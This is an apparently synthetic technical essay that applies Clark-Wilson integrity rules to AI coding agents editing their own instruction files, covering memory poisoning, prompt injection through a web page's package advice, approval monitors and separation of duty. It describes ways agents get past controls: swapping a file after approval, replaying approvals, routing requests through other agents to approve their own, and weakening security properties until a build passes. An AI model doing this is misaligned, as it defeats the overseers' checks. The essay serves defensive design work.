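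If a company asked a language model to decide whether a proposed rule is safe, C5 would require the model to be right about every possible note. Pant and colleagues' result, covered earlier, rules out such a guarantee inside a standard model.

Good test results can't replace the guarantee. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer outside the answering model that checks whether the source of an update to an agent's memory supports it. In a test, the layer accepted all 60 supported updates and rejected all 179 difficult unsupported ones. Even if those 179 cases were a random sample, the result would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.7% at 95% confidence, and an attacker would look for the cases in which the check fails.

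The check also tests only whether its source supports a note, not whether that source is allowed to set rules for the company. A note that correctly reported the web page's advice would pass.

Certification also applies to a particular program. If a provider updates a hosted model, the reviewer's conclusions may no longer hold, and the company may have no way to inspect what changed.

A model can still work inside a TP if another program has the final say. Let the model write any candidate file it likes, and let ordinary software apply this rule:

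new file = candidate, if the candidate passes the check; otherwise, the old file

If the check accepts only valid files, the whole procedure satisfies C5 however badly the model behaves, so the reviewer has to certify only the check. This works for the test command because a short program can recognise a valid line. For a free-text rule, the check would have to recognise a safe instruction, and nobody knows how to write a program that does that.

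### What an IVP can check in prose

An IVP for the instruction file could confirm that the required headings are present and that the test command is on the approved list. It could also replay the change log from an empty file and compare the result with the current file. This resembles balancing the books, because every line needs a matching entry in the log. If someone edited the file without using the certified program, the two versions would differ.

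All of these checks concern form, so the file would pass if the package rule entered through the editing program with a proper log entry. The workshop's assurance group had a similar worry that IVPs in general would miss whatever the TP's designer forgot. A programmer would probably write the IVP from the same specification as the TP, and most mistakes in specifications are omissions.

Clark and Wilson replied that an IVP should compare the data with the outside world as well as with itself. For example, a company balances its stock records and then counts the boxes in the storeroom. They said the model works best when the data can be compared with something outside the computer, and gave weather forecasts as an example of data that can't be checked until later.

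An integrity verification procedure (IVP) can run the test command in an instruction file to see whether it works, or check the company's registry to see whether a package address is current. But a rule such as "prefer short functions" can only be checked against what the maintainers want. The company could ask them, much as bank auditors write to customers to confirm their balances.

Such checks also become outdated. The workshop's auditing group suggested stamping each CDI with the time of its last IVP, because confidence in the data falls over time. This would suit package addresses, because someone else can take over an address without any change to the file.

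Checking each line separately isn't enough for prose either. *MemPoison* (2026) describes attacks in which several stored fragments look plausible individually and do harm only when an agent retrieves them together. An instruction file could have the same problem. One edit might add "the address on the wiki is our package mirror", and another "install from our package mirror without asking". A reviewer might reasonably approve either edit if the other weren't there. The workshop raised this doubt about combining valid changes, and it is harder to resolve when the changes are sentences.

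The assurance group also insisted on including the programs that present data to users, since a correct record is no help if the display is wrong. An agent's equivalent is the part of the harness that loads the instruction file. Codex's size limit, for example, can keep a valid rule near the end of the file from reaching the model.

### CW-Lite, an earlier relaxation

Full certification was too demanding for most software long before language models. Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer (2006), in *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications*, observed that the older integrity models were designed in the expectation that thorough program analysis would soon be available, but it still wasn't. Most widely used systems therefore ran without any such check.

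Their alternative, CW-Lite, drops the formal verification of programs and requires filters only where untrusted data comes in. Suppose information flows from subject sᵢ to subject s through an input I. If s does not filter I, then CW-Lite requires

level(sᵢ) ≥ level(s)

A trusted program may read unfiltered data only from sources at least as trusted as itself. Clark and Wilson's original model would require the program to filter every input, because the programmer can't know in advance which inputs an attacker might reach.

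Shankar and colleagues built this into SELinux, an access-control system for Linux. By default, a program could receive only trusted data. Its developer had to mark each input that needed untrusted data and write a filter for it. A separate tool searched the security policy for unfiltered routes from untrusted programs to trusted ones.

Shankar and colleagues tried this on OpenSSH, which lets people log in to a computer remotely. In one case, the policy allowed OpenSSH's most trusted parts to read from a terminal device that 200 untrusted kinds of program could write to. Those parts didn't need this access, so the researchers removed it. After they had dealt with the cases that required only general knowledge of the system, 15 risky read permissions remained, and OpenSSH needed three of them.

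A harness could apply the same method to the instruction file. By default, the editing program would read only the maintainers' text, and it would accept test commands from notes through one marked input. Much of the benefit might come from finding that most notes don't need to go into the file.

But CW-Lite only establishes that a filter is present, and Shankar and colleagues left its correctness to the developer. If a company marked a language model as the filter for free-text rules, the system would satisfy CW-Lite but could still admit the package rule.

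### Typed releases in Context-to-Execution Integrity

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies a similar idea to an agent's tool calls. Its system, CXI, treats some fields of a call as protected because they determine what the call does. These include the choice of tool, the recipient of a message and the record that somebody approved the action.

Untrusted text can fill a protected field only through a *typed release*. A model may propose a value, but the value stays untrusted until ordinary software converts it to a standard form and checks it against trusted information. The release applies to only one field. For example, a build log can supply the path of the file that failed, but that path can't be used to choose a command or as an approval.

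The software that issues a release does the job of a TP under C5. CXI also checks two things that a typed value doesn't settle:

- For a payload such as a code patch, it checks that someone has authorised the exact effect, including which files change and from which starting version.
- For the call as a whole, it checks that the action may happen now, so untrusted text can't trigger extra retries.

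All the permissions have to refer to the same action. If the agent changes the patch after the check, the permission no longer applies.

Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 coding episodes, and none produced an unauthorised field, effect or call. The agent completed 231 tasks safely, or 58%. Of the rest, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output and 61 because nothing authorised the proposed effect. In the other 35, the action ran but didn't complete the task.

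In a separate test of 192 cases, checking only that the tool call had the right structure let every unauthorised action run. CXI stopped them all and still allowed the legitimate ones. The models weren't reliable by themselves either. In one adversarial test, open-weight models proposed unauthorised values in 196 of 300 cases, and still did so in 67 when a prompt explained the policy.

The security results depend on people classifying every field correctly. The policies covered 24 kinds of action with 149 fields and needed 141 tests. A first review found 18 faults, nine of them severe, including an approval given in natural language. Santos-Grueiro fixed these but warns that policies written by other people would need their own review.

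CXI would handle the instruction file's test command well. It could also ensure that the free-text rule enters the file exactly as authorised, but somebody else would have to decide whether to authorise it. CXI lets an agent copy untrusted text into fields that have no effect, such as comments, and treats that text as untrusted if an agent reads it later. An instruction file has no such fields because agents read the whole file as instructions, so even a quotation from a stranger could influence them.

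### Staged writes in MemTX

MemTX applies transactions to an agent's memory. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, separate writing something down from accepting it as a belief. A new record starts out tentative, much like a UDI, and a fixed procedure decides whether to commit it:

1. **Evidence.** The writer's stated confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority score of at least 0.9.
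2. **Validity.** The record must apply at the current time.
3. **Conflict.** If another record gives a different value for the same thing, the system rejects an update that has arrived too late. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user.
4. **Dependencies.** The record must not derive from anything that the system is withdrawing.

MemTX also stops an agent from taking an irreversible action, such as paying a refund, while relevant changes are still tentative. If someone later revokes a record, MemTX withdraws or quarantines everything with a recorded link to that record and notes any action it can't undo.

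The main test had 90 cases, 60 of them traps and 30 legitimate tasks. Another 56 cases combined several problems. The table compares the share of cases handled correctly by MemTX and by the best of eight alternatives.

| Model | Main test: MemTX | Main test: best alternative | Harder test: MemTX | Harder test: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 44.6% |
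| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% |

In another 24 refund episodes, MemTX was the only system that never led any model to take an irreversible action based on a wrong value. Li and colleagues wrote the cases around the kinds of failure MemTX addresses, so its advantage may be smaller on other cases.

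They also report two failures that matter for Clark and Wilson's rules. In one group of cases, an agent copied private text into a shared summary without declaring where the text came from. Every system failed every case, because a check on declared sources had nothing to examine. In the other group, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated update, but the agent retried it in a new transaction. The newer record already existed when that transaction began, so the update no longer counted as late. With three of the five models, no system's check for late updates worked in these cases.

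Both failures come from judging one transaction at a time. C4's log could help with the repeated attempt if the editing program checked each new edit against the rejected ones in the log. The missing source is harder to fix and would require the harness to keep origin labels, as in TMA-NM.

The package note shows another gap in MemTX, whose conflict check needs an existing entry to compare with the new one. If memory already lists the company's registry as the source for that package, MemTX rejects the stranger's address because the registry has more authority. If memory holds nothing about the package, there is no conflict, and a model that is 60% confident in the advice could commit it as a belief.

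### Tasks that must act on untrusted text

Some tasks require an agent to base its actions on untrusted text. A developer who asks an agent to fix a reported bug wants the report to determine what code the agent changes. Jiang and colleagues point out that blocking all influence from untrusted memory would also block tasks whose next step depends on it. They cite AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks, none of which the tested versions of CaMeL completed.

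C5 allows this influence but requires the result to be valid whatever the text contains, so applying the rule depends on whether a program can check the result. For a bug fix, a program can check part of the result. CXI's software for code patches rejects changes outside the permitted files, attempts to disable automated tests, and scripts that would run during installation. The bug report can influence everything else in the patch, and the project's tests then show whether the code still works.

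Passing these checks doesn't make a patch correct. In a separate review of 40 tasks, all passed CXI's checks, but 11 still needed a person to look at them, for reasons such as missing tests or an unclear approval. An attacker could also submit a report requesting a change that weakens security but passes every test. The company can limit the damage by having the agent submit the patch for review instead of releasing it.

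A judgement is harder to check than a patch. If the developer asks which of two packages is better maintained, the agent has to rely on what strangers have written, and a false answer looks much like a true one. Putting the answer in a fixed format doesn't solve this. PerMIT can turn untrusted notes into a structured summary, but it still treats the summary as untrusted.

The hardest case is PFI's example of following an installation guide from the web. The harness can run the guide's commands in an isolated environment and discard it if something goes wrong. But if the developer needs the result on the real machine, someone has to judge the commands.

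The maintainers can avoid some of these problems by giving the package rule a narrower form. The instruction file could have a field for the package's source instead of a sentence, and the editing program could accept only registries that the company already uses. A reviewer could certify that program. The web page could then influence which approved registry the agent uses, but it couldn't add a new one. If the package were available only from the stranger's address, the program would reject the edit, and the developer would have to decide whether to trust the address.

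## Separation of duty among models, programs and people

When no certified program can tell whether an edit to the instruction file is safe, another party has to decide. Under Clark and Wilson's model, that party must not be the one that proposed the edit. This is an example of *separation of duty*, which divides a sensitive operation so that no party can complete it alone.

Clark and Wilson's example is a company buying goods. The company authorises an order, records the arrival of the goods, records the arrival of the invoice, and authorises the payment. If a different person carries out each step, a false entry at one step should conflict with what somebody else knows. A clerk who carries out all four steps can order from a company that doesn't exist, record a delivery that never came, and pay the invoice, and the books will still balance.

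Comparing the records with each other would not reveal this fraud. Separation of duty protects the records' agreement with the real world, because the person who records the delivery must have seen the boxes.

The Clark-Wilson model's most basic separation-of-duty rule, which underlies C3 and E4, is that anyone who may create or certify a well-formed transaction may not execute it. Otherwise a programmer could certify a payment program with a hidden flaw and then exploit the flaw.

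All of this assumes that the parties don't collude. If the buyer and the storekeeper agree to share the money, the false delivery record will match the false order. Clark and Wilson suggest choosing people for each step at random, so that two conspirators could work together only by chance. This makes collusion riskier but can't rule it out.

### An agent that edits its own instructions

Suppose the agent in the package example wants to move the advice from its notes into the instruction file. The steps correspond roughly to those of a purchase:

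| Buying goods | Editing the instruction file |
|---|---|
| Authorise the order | Propose the new rule |
| Record the arrival of the goods | Confirm who controls the package's address |
| Match the invoice to the order and the delivery | Check that the rule contains the confirmed address |
| Authorise the payment | Write the rule to the file |

An agent that carries out all four steps can accidentally produce the same result as the clerk's fraud. It takes the rule from its note, confirms the address by rereading the note, and edits the file. The note, the file and the change log then match, even if a stranger controls the address.

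Asking a sub-agent to approve the edit may not help, because its approval adds no new evidence about the address if it knows only what the delegation message contains. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites an industry analysis with a similar warning that agents can get around the rule against approving one's own request by routing requests through each other.

The certification rule also matters because coding agents write programs. An agent that wrote the editing program or its tests shouldn't use that program on the instruction file. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe the same danger for agents that improve their own harness. Their build fails if a change breaks a proved security property, but an agent that can edit the property can weaken it until the build passes. They therefore want a separate party to hold the evaluation criteria.

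### A program, a second model or a person as approver

| Approver | What it can judge | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Format, permitted values, origin labels, and whether a file has changed since approval | It accepts any harmful edit that its rules don't cover |
| Second model | What a sentence means and whether it fits the user's request | Text can sway it, and it may repeat the first model's mistakes |
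| Person | What the company wants, and facts from outside the computer | People stop reading after many requests, or lack the facts they need |

A fixed program gives the same answer for the same input, and persuasive wording doesn't affect it, but it can't evaluate an address that isn't on its list.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model, a classifier, that approves or blocks the agent's riskier tool calls in place of the user. The harness gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and everything the tools returned. The agent therefore can't argue for an action, and instructions in a hostile web page can't reach the classifier directly. When Anthropic left this text in, the classifier did worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

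The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history. Removing the tool results also leaves the classifier unable to tell whether the agent looked up a value or invented it.

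This design gives less protection when the action is an edit to the instruction file. The harness can withhold the web page from the classifier, but the proposed rule repeats the page's advice, and the classifier has to read the rule to judge it. According to Anthropic's description, edits inside the project directory also skip the classifier, because people can review them through version control. This includes edits to a project's CLAUDE.md, unless another rule covers them.

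A person can contact the package's publisher and ask, which neither the program nor the model can do alone. In a company, the approver can be a colleague rather than the developer who ran the session. A developer who works alone can only separate their own duties from the agent's.

### When two reviewers make the same mistake

Adding a second reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of bad edits. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a bad edit is

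0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

Now suppose a shared cause, such as a gap in both models' training, makes both miss 5% of bad edits. Each must then miss a fraction q of the remaining 95%, so that its total is still 10%:

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.053

If those other misses are independent, the chance that both miss is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

About 5.3% of bad edits now get past both reviewers, more than five times as many as before, even though neither reviewer has become less accurate. If an attacker could submit 20 different bad edits without raising suspicion, the chance that at least one got through would be about 66%, compared with about 18% before.

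The correlation between two reviewers' misses, ρ, is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If the reviewers miss fractions m₁ and m₂ of bad edits, then

both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

In the example above, ρ is about 0.47. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a higher correlation among strong models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better, using 400 pairs with known labels. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and the models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. With that correlation, two reviewers that each miss 10% of bad edits would both miss about 6% of them.

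A weaker model can be a more useful second reviewer than another strong one. On the same pairs, the errors of frontier models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, though the open-weight models were wrong about 34% of the time. If such a model were paired with a reviewer that misses 10%, the formula gives a joint miss rate of about 4.4%, lower than for the two strong reviewers. But if the weak model erred as often on good edits, it would reject about a third of them.

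Large panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth about

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth four to six independent votes. The models are now old and many of the items were ambiguous, but Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that newer models haven't removed the problem.

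Choosing models from different developers may help less than expected. In Hossain and colleagues' test, frontier models from different developers shared about as many errors as models from the same developer, and Kohli found only a small difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found substantially higher correlations within one developer's models, and among more accurate models. Even a different kind of model may not be independent, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between general language models and specialised decision models.

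### Copies of one model and reviewers that read the same page

If two approvers are copies of one model, they have the same weights, and a fresh context removes only the influence of the earlier conversation. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, tested this with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. A model scored 27.1% when it reviewed its own work in the same session and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that could easily be chance. (The score combines how many errors a review finds with how many of its findings are real.)

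Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one fresh review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from ability rather than independence. Song also could not verify all the records of the same-model reviews.

A less able reviewer can do harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review each other's solutions to 116 programming problems.

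| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

The reviewers in this test could replace the solution with their own, which is how GPT-5.5 turned working programs into broken ones. Under Clark and Wilson's separation of duty, a reviewer of the instruction file could accept or reject an edit but not rewrite it. A poor reviewer could then block good edits but couldn't insert a bad one of its own.

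None of these tests used text written to mislead the reviewers. An attacker adds another shared cause of error, because both reviewers may read the same hostile page. The attacker can also search for wording that fools both, so they may fail together much more often under attack than on average. *The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that a submitted code change can contain instructions aimed at the model reviewing it. It recommends consensus among several agents as the main remedy for missed defects, but correlated errors weaken that remedy.

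Giving reviewers different evidence may matter more than using different models. In the purchasing example, the storekeeper is useful because they count the boxes rather than just reread the order. Similarly, one reviewer could read the proposed rule while another looks up the package in the publisher's registry without seeing the web page. Even two copies of one model would then be harder to fool with the same text, as long as the attacker doesn't control the registry.

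### The governed execution architecture

Jing's system separates the duties around an agent's actions instead of adding another reviewer of its text. It has four roles:

1. The planner, which is the agent, drafts an action.
2. A policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person.
3. An executor with the necessary privileges checks the approval and carries out the action.
4. An auditor regularly reviews a log of the other steps.

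The gate, its policy and the log are ordinary software and files that the agent can't modify. The agent may submit an action as a record with fixed fields, such as an operation and a file path, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a shell command.

Each approval can be used once and covers only the exact bytes that the executor will run. An earlier version checked only the stated intention, so an agent could get a file approved, swap it for another and run that. In a live test of seven such tricks, two deleted a decoy file. After Jing added the check on the bytes, none of the seven ran. Replay attacks also sometimes succeeded until Jing made each approval expire after one use.

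Jing tested the system on 313 cases. The table counts attacks that disguise a forbidden command, for example by writing a path in an unusual form.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

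The sandbox accounts for the drop from 30.8% to 7.7%, so separating the roles was not enough to stop many of the attacks. The sandbox also caused all six refusals among the 54 harmless tasks. The gate allowed work in some folders that the sandbox did not, and matching their lists of allowed folders might prevent many of these refusals.

The last row comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, five had an effect. The overall rate was similar to the simulation's, but different attacks succeeded. One of the five deleted a file on another disk volume, where the sandbox didn't restrict deletion.

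For comparison, Jing tested three models on 150 cases, instructing them to require explicit approval before anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8% of the disguised attacks, and GPT-6 Astra let through all of them. Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would approve its own request, so these figures overstate how often the models approved an attack outright. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five trials for only 49% to 71% of cases.

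An auditor needs a complete log, as rule C4 requires. When eight processes wrote to Jing's log at once, 31% of the records disappeared without an error message, until a file lock fixed the problem. Jing doesn't cover collusion between agents, so the results don't show what happens if a hijacked agent persuades another to approve its request.

### Approval of exact bytes in L3M

L3M, a harness built at Amazon, also ties approval to a file's exact content. It uses a *hash*, a short value that software computes from the file's bytes and that changes if the file changes.

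Eisenach and colleagues apply this to Makefiles, which list the commands that build a program. An agent may edit a Makefile, but only a person can approve it:

1. The person reads the file and runs an approval command that agents can't use.
2. L3M computes a hash of the Makefile, the files it directly includes and the scripts it calls.
3. It stores the hash where no agent session can write.
4. Before each build, it compares the stored hash with the current files. If anybody has edited them, the build doesn't run until a person approves the new version.

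A harness could protect an instruction file in the same way and refuse to load any version that nobody had approved. The hash would also have to cover imported files. Unlike Jing's single-use approvals, this approval would last as long as the bytes stayed the same, which suits a file that the harness loads in every session. But the hash can't show whether the person who approved the file understood it, or whether an address in it has a new owner.

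L3M already controls its agents' shared instructions, but by a different method. A *persona* holds instructions, a personality and lasting memories, which L3M puts at the top of the system prompt. Agents can propose improvements to a shared persona, but only a person can publish them. Each agent can also freely edit its own copy, which L3M loads the next time the agent starts. A hostile page could therefore still get a rule into one agent's standing instructions without anyone's approval. The agent's permissions would limit what it could then do, such as which hosts it could contact.

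L3M can also separate duties between agents. One agent may write and compile a program but not run it, and another may run the finished program but not change it. Compiling can execute code, so the first agent still needs a sandbox.

A reviewer model without tools judges actions that L3M can neither undo nor confine in advance. If the reviewer objects, the agent can choose a safer method, withdraw the request or defend it. A person decides only if the two still disagree. Eisenach and colleagues tried this on 37 command-line tasks, with Claude Opus 5 as the agent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer. Only 2.4% of the reviewed calls would have needed a person's decision. Review didn't measurably change how many tasks the agent completed, but it increased the number of model calls by about 85%.

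The reviewer first objected to about a third of the calls, but it judged the call safe at the end of about 90% of second rounds. These tasks contained no attacks, so the agent may have cleared up real misunderstandings. But the exchange gives a hijacked agent a chance to argue for a harmful call, which is why Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what its classifier reads.

L3M also has a mode in which nothing needs review, because it includes only tools whose effects L3M can undo or limit in advance. In this mode, the share of tasks solved within three attempts fell from 41.7% to 27.0%. Claude Code without permission checks solved 59.5%, but L3M had not yet been tuned.

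### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of agents' permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people had stopped reading the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), about how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or tiredness rather than growing trust.

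Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not fall.

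These testers were not protecting their own work and might have been more careful if they had been. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because the study supported its decision to make the classifier the default. Even so, the testers caught 5% of obviously dangerous commands, which suggests that a person who approves every action provides very little separation of duty.

The results also show that a tired person adds little to a model. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and people caught only 6 of those, so requiring both approvals would still have let 110 through. People caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% overall, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

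Approval prompts often omit what a person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made the effect clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For instance, each of the two package-mirror edits described earlier looks harmless without the other.

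*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited, and contrasts a guard that asks five questions a day with one that asks five hundred. Anthropic's data gives some support for asking rarely and about larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans differ from permission requests in other ways, and a rejection may only mean that the user wanted a different approach, but the higher rate suggests that people read the plans.

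An instruction file changes far less often than an agent runs commands, so a company could reasonably have a colleague read every edit. For the package rule, the request should show the exact new text, the web page it came from and any earlier edits it depends on. The colleague would still have to ask the publisher to find out who controls the address.
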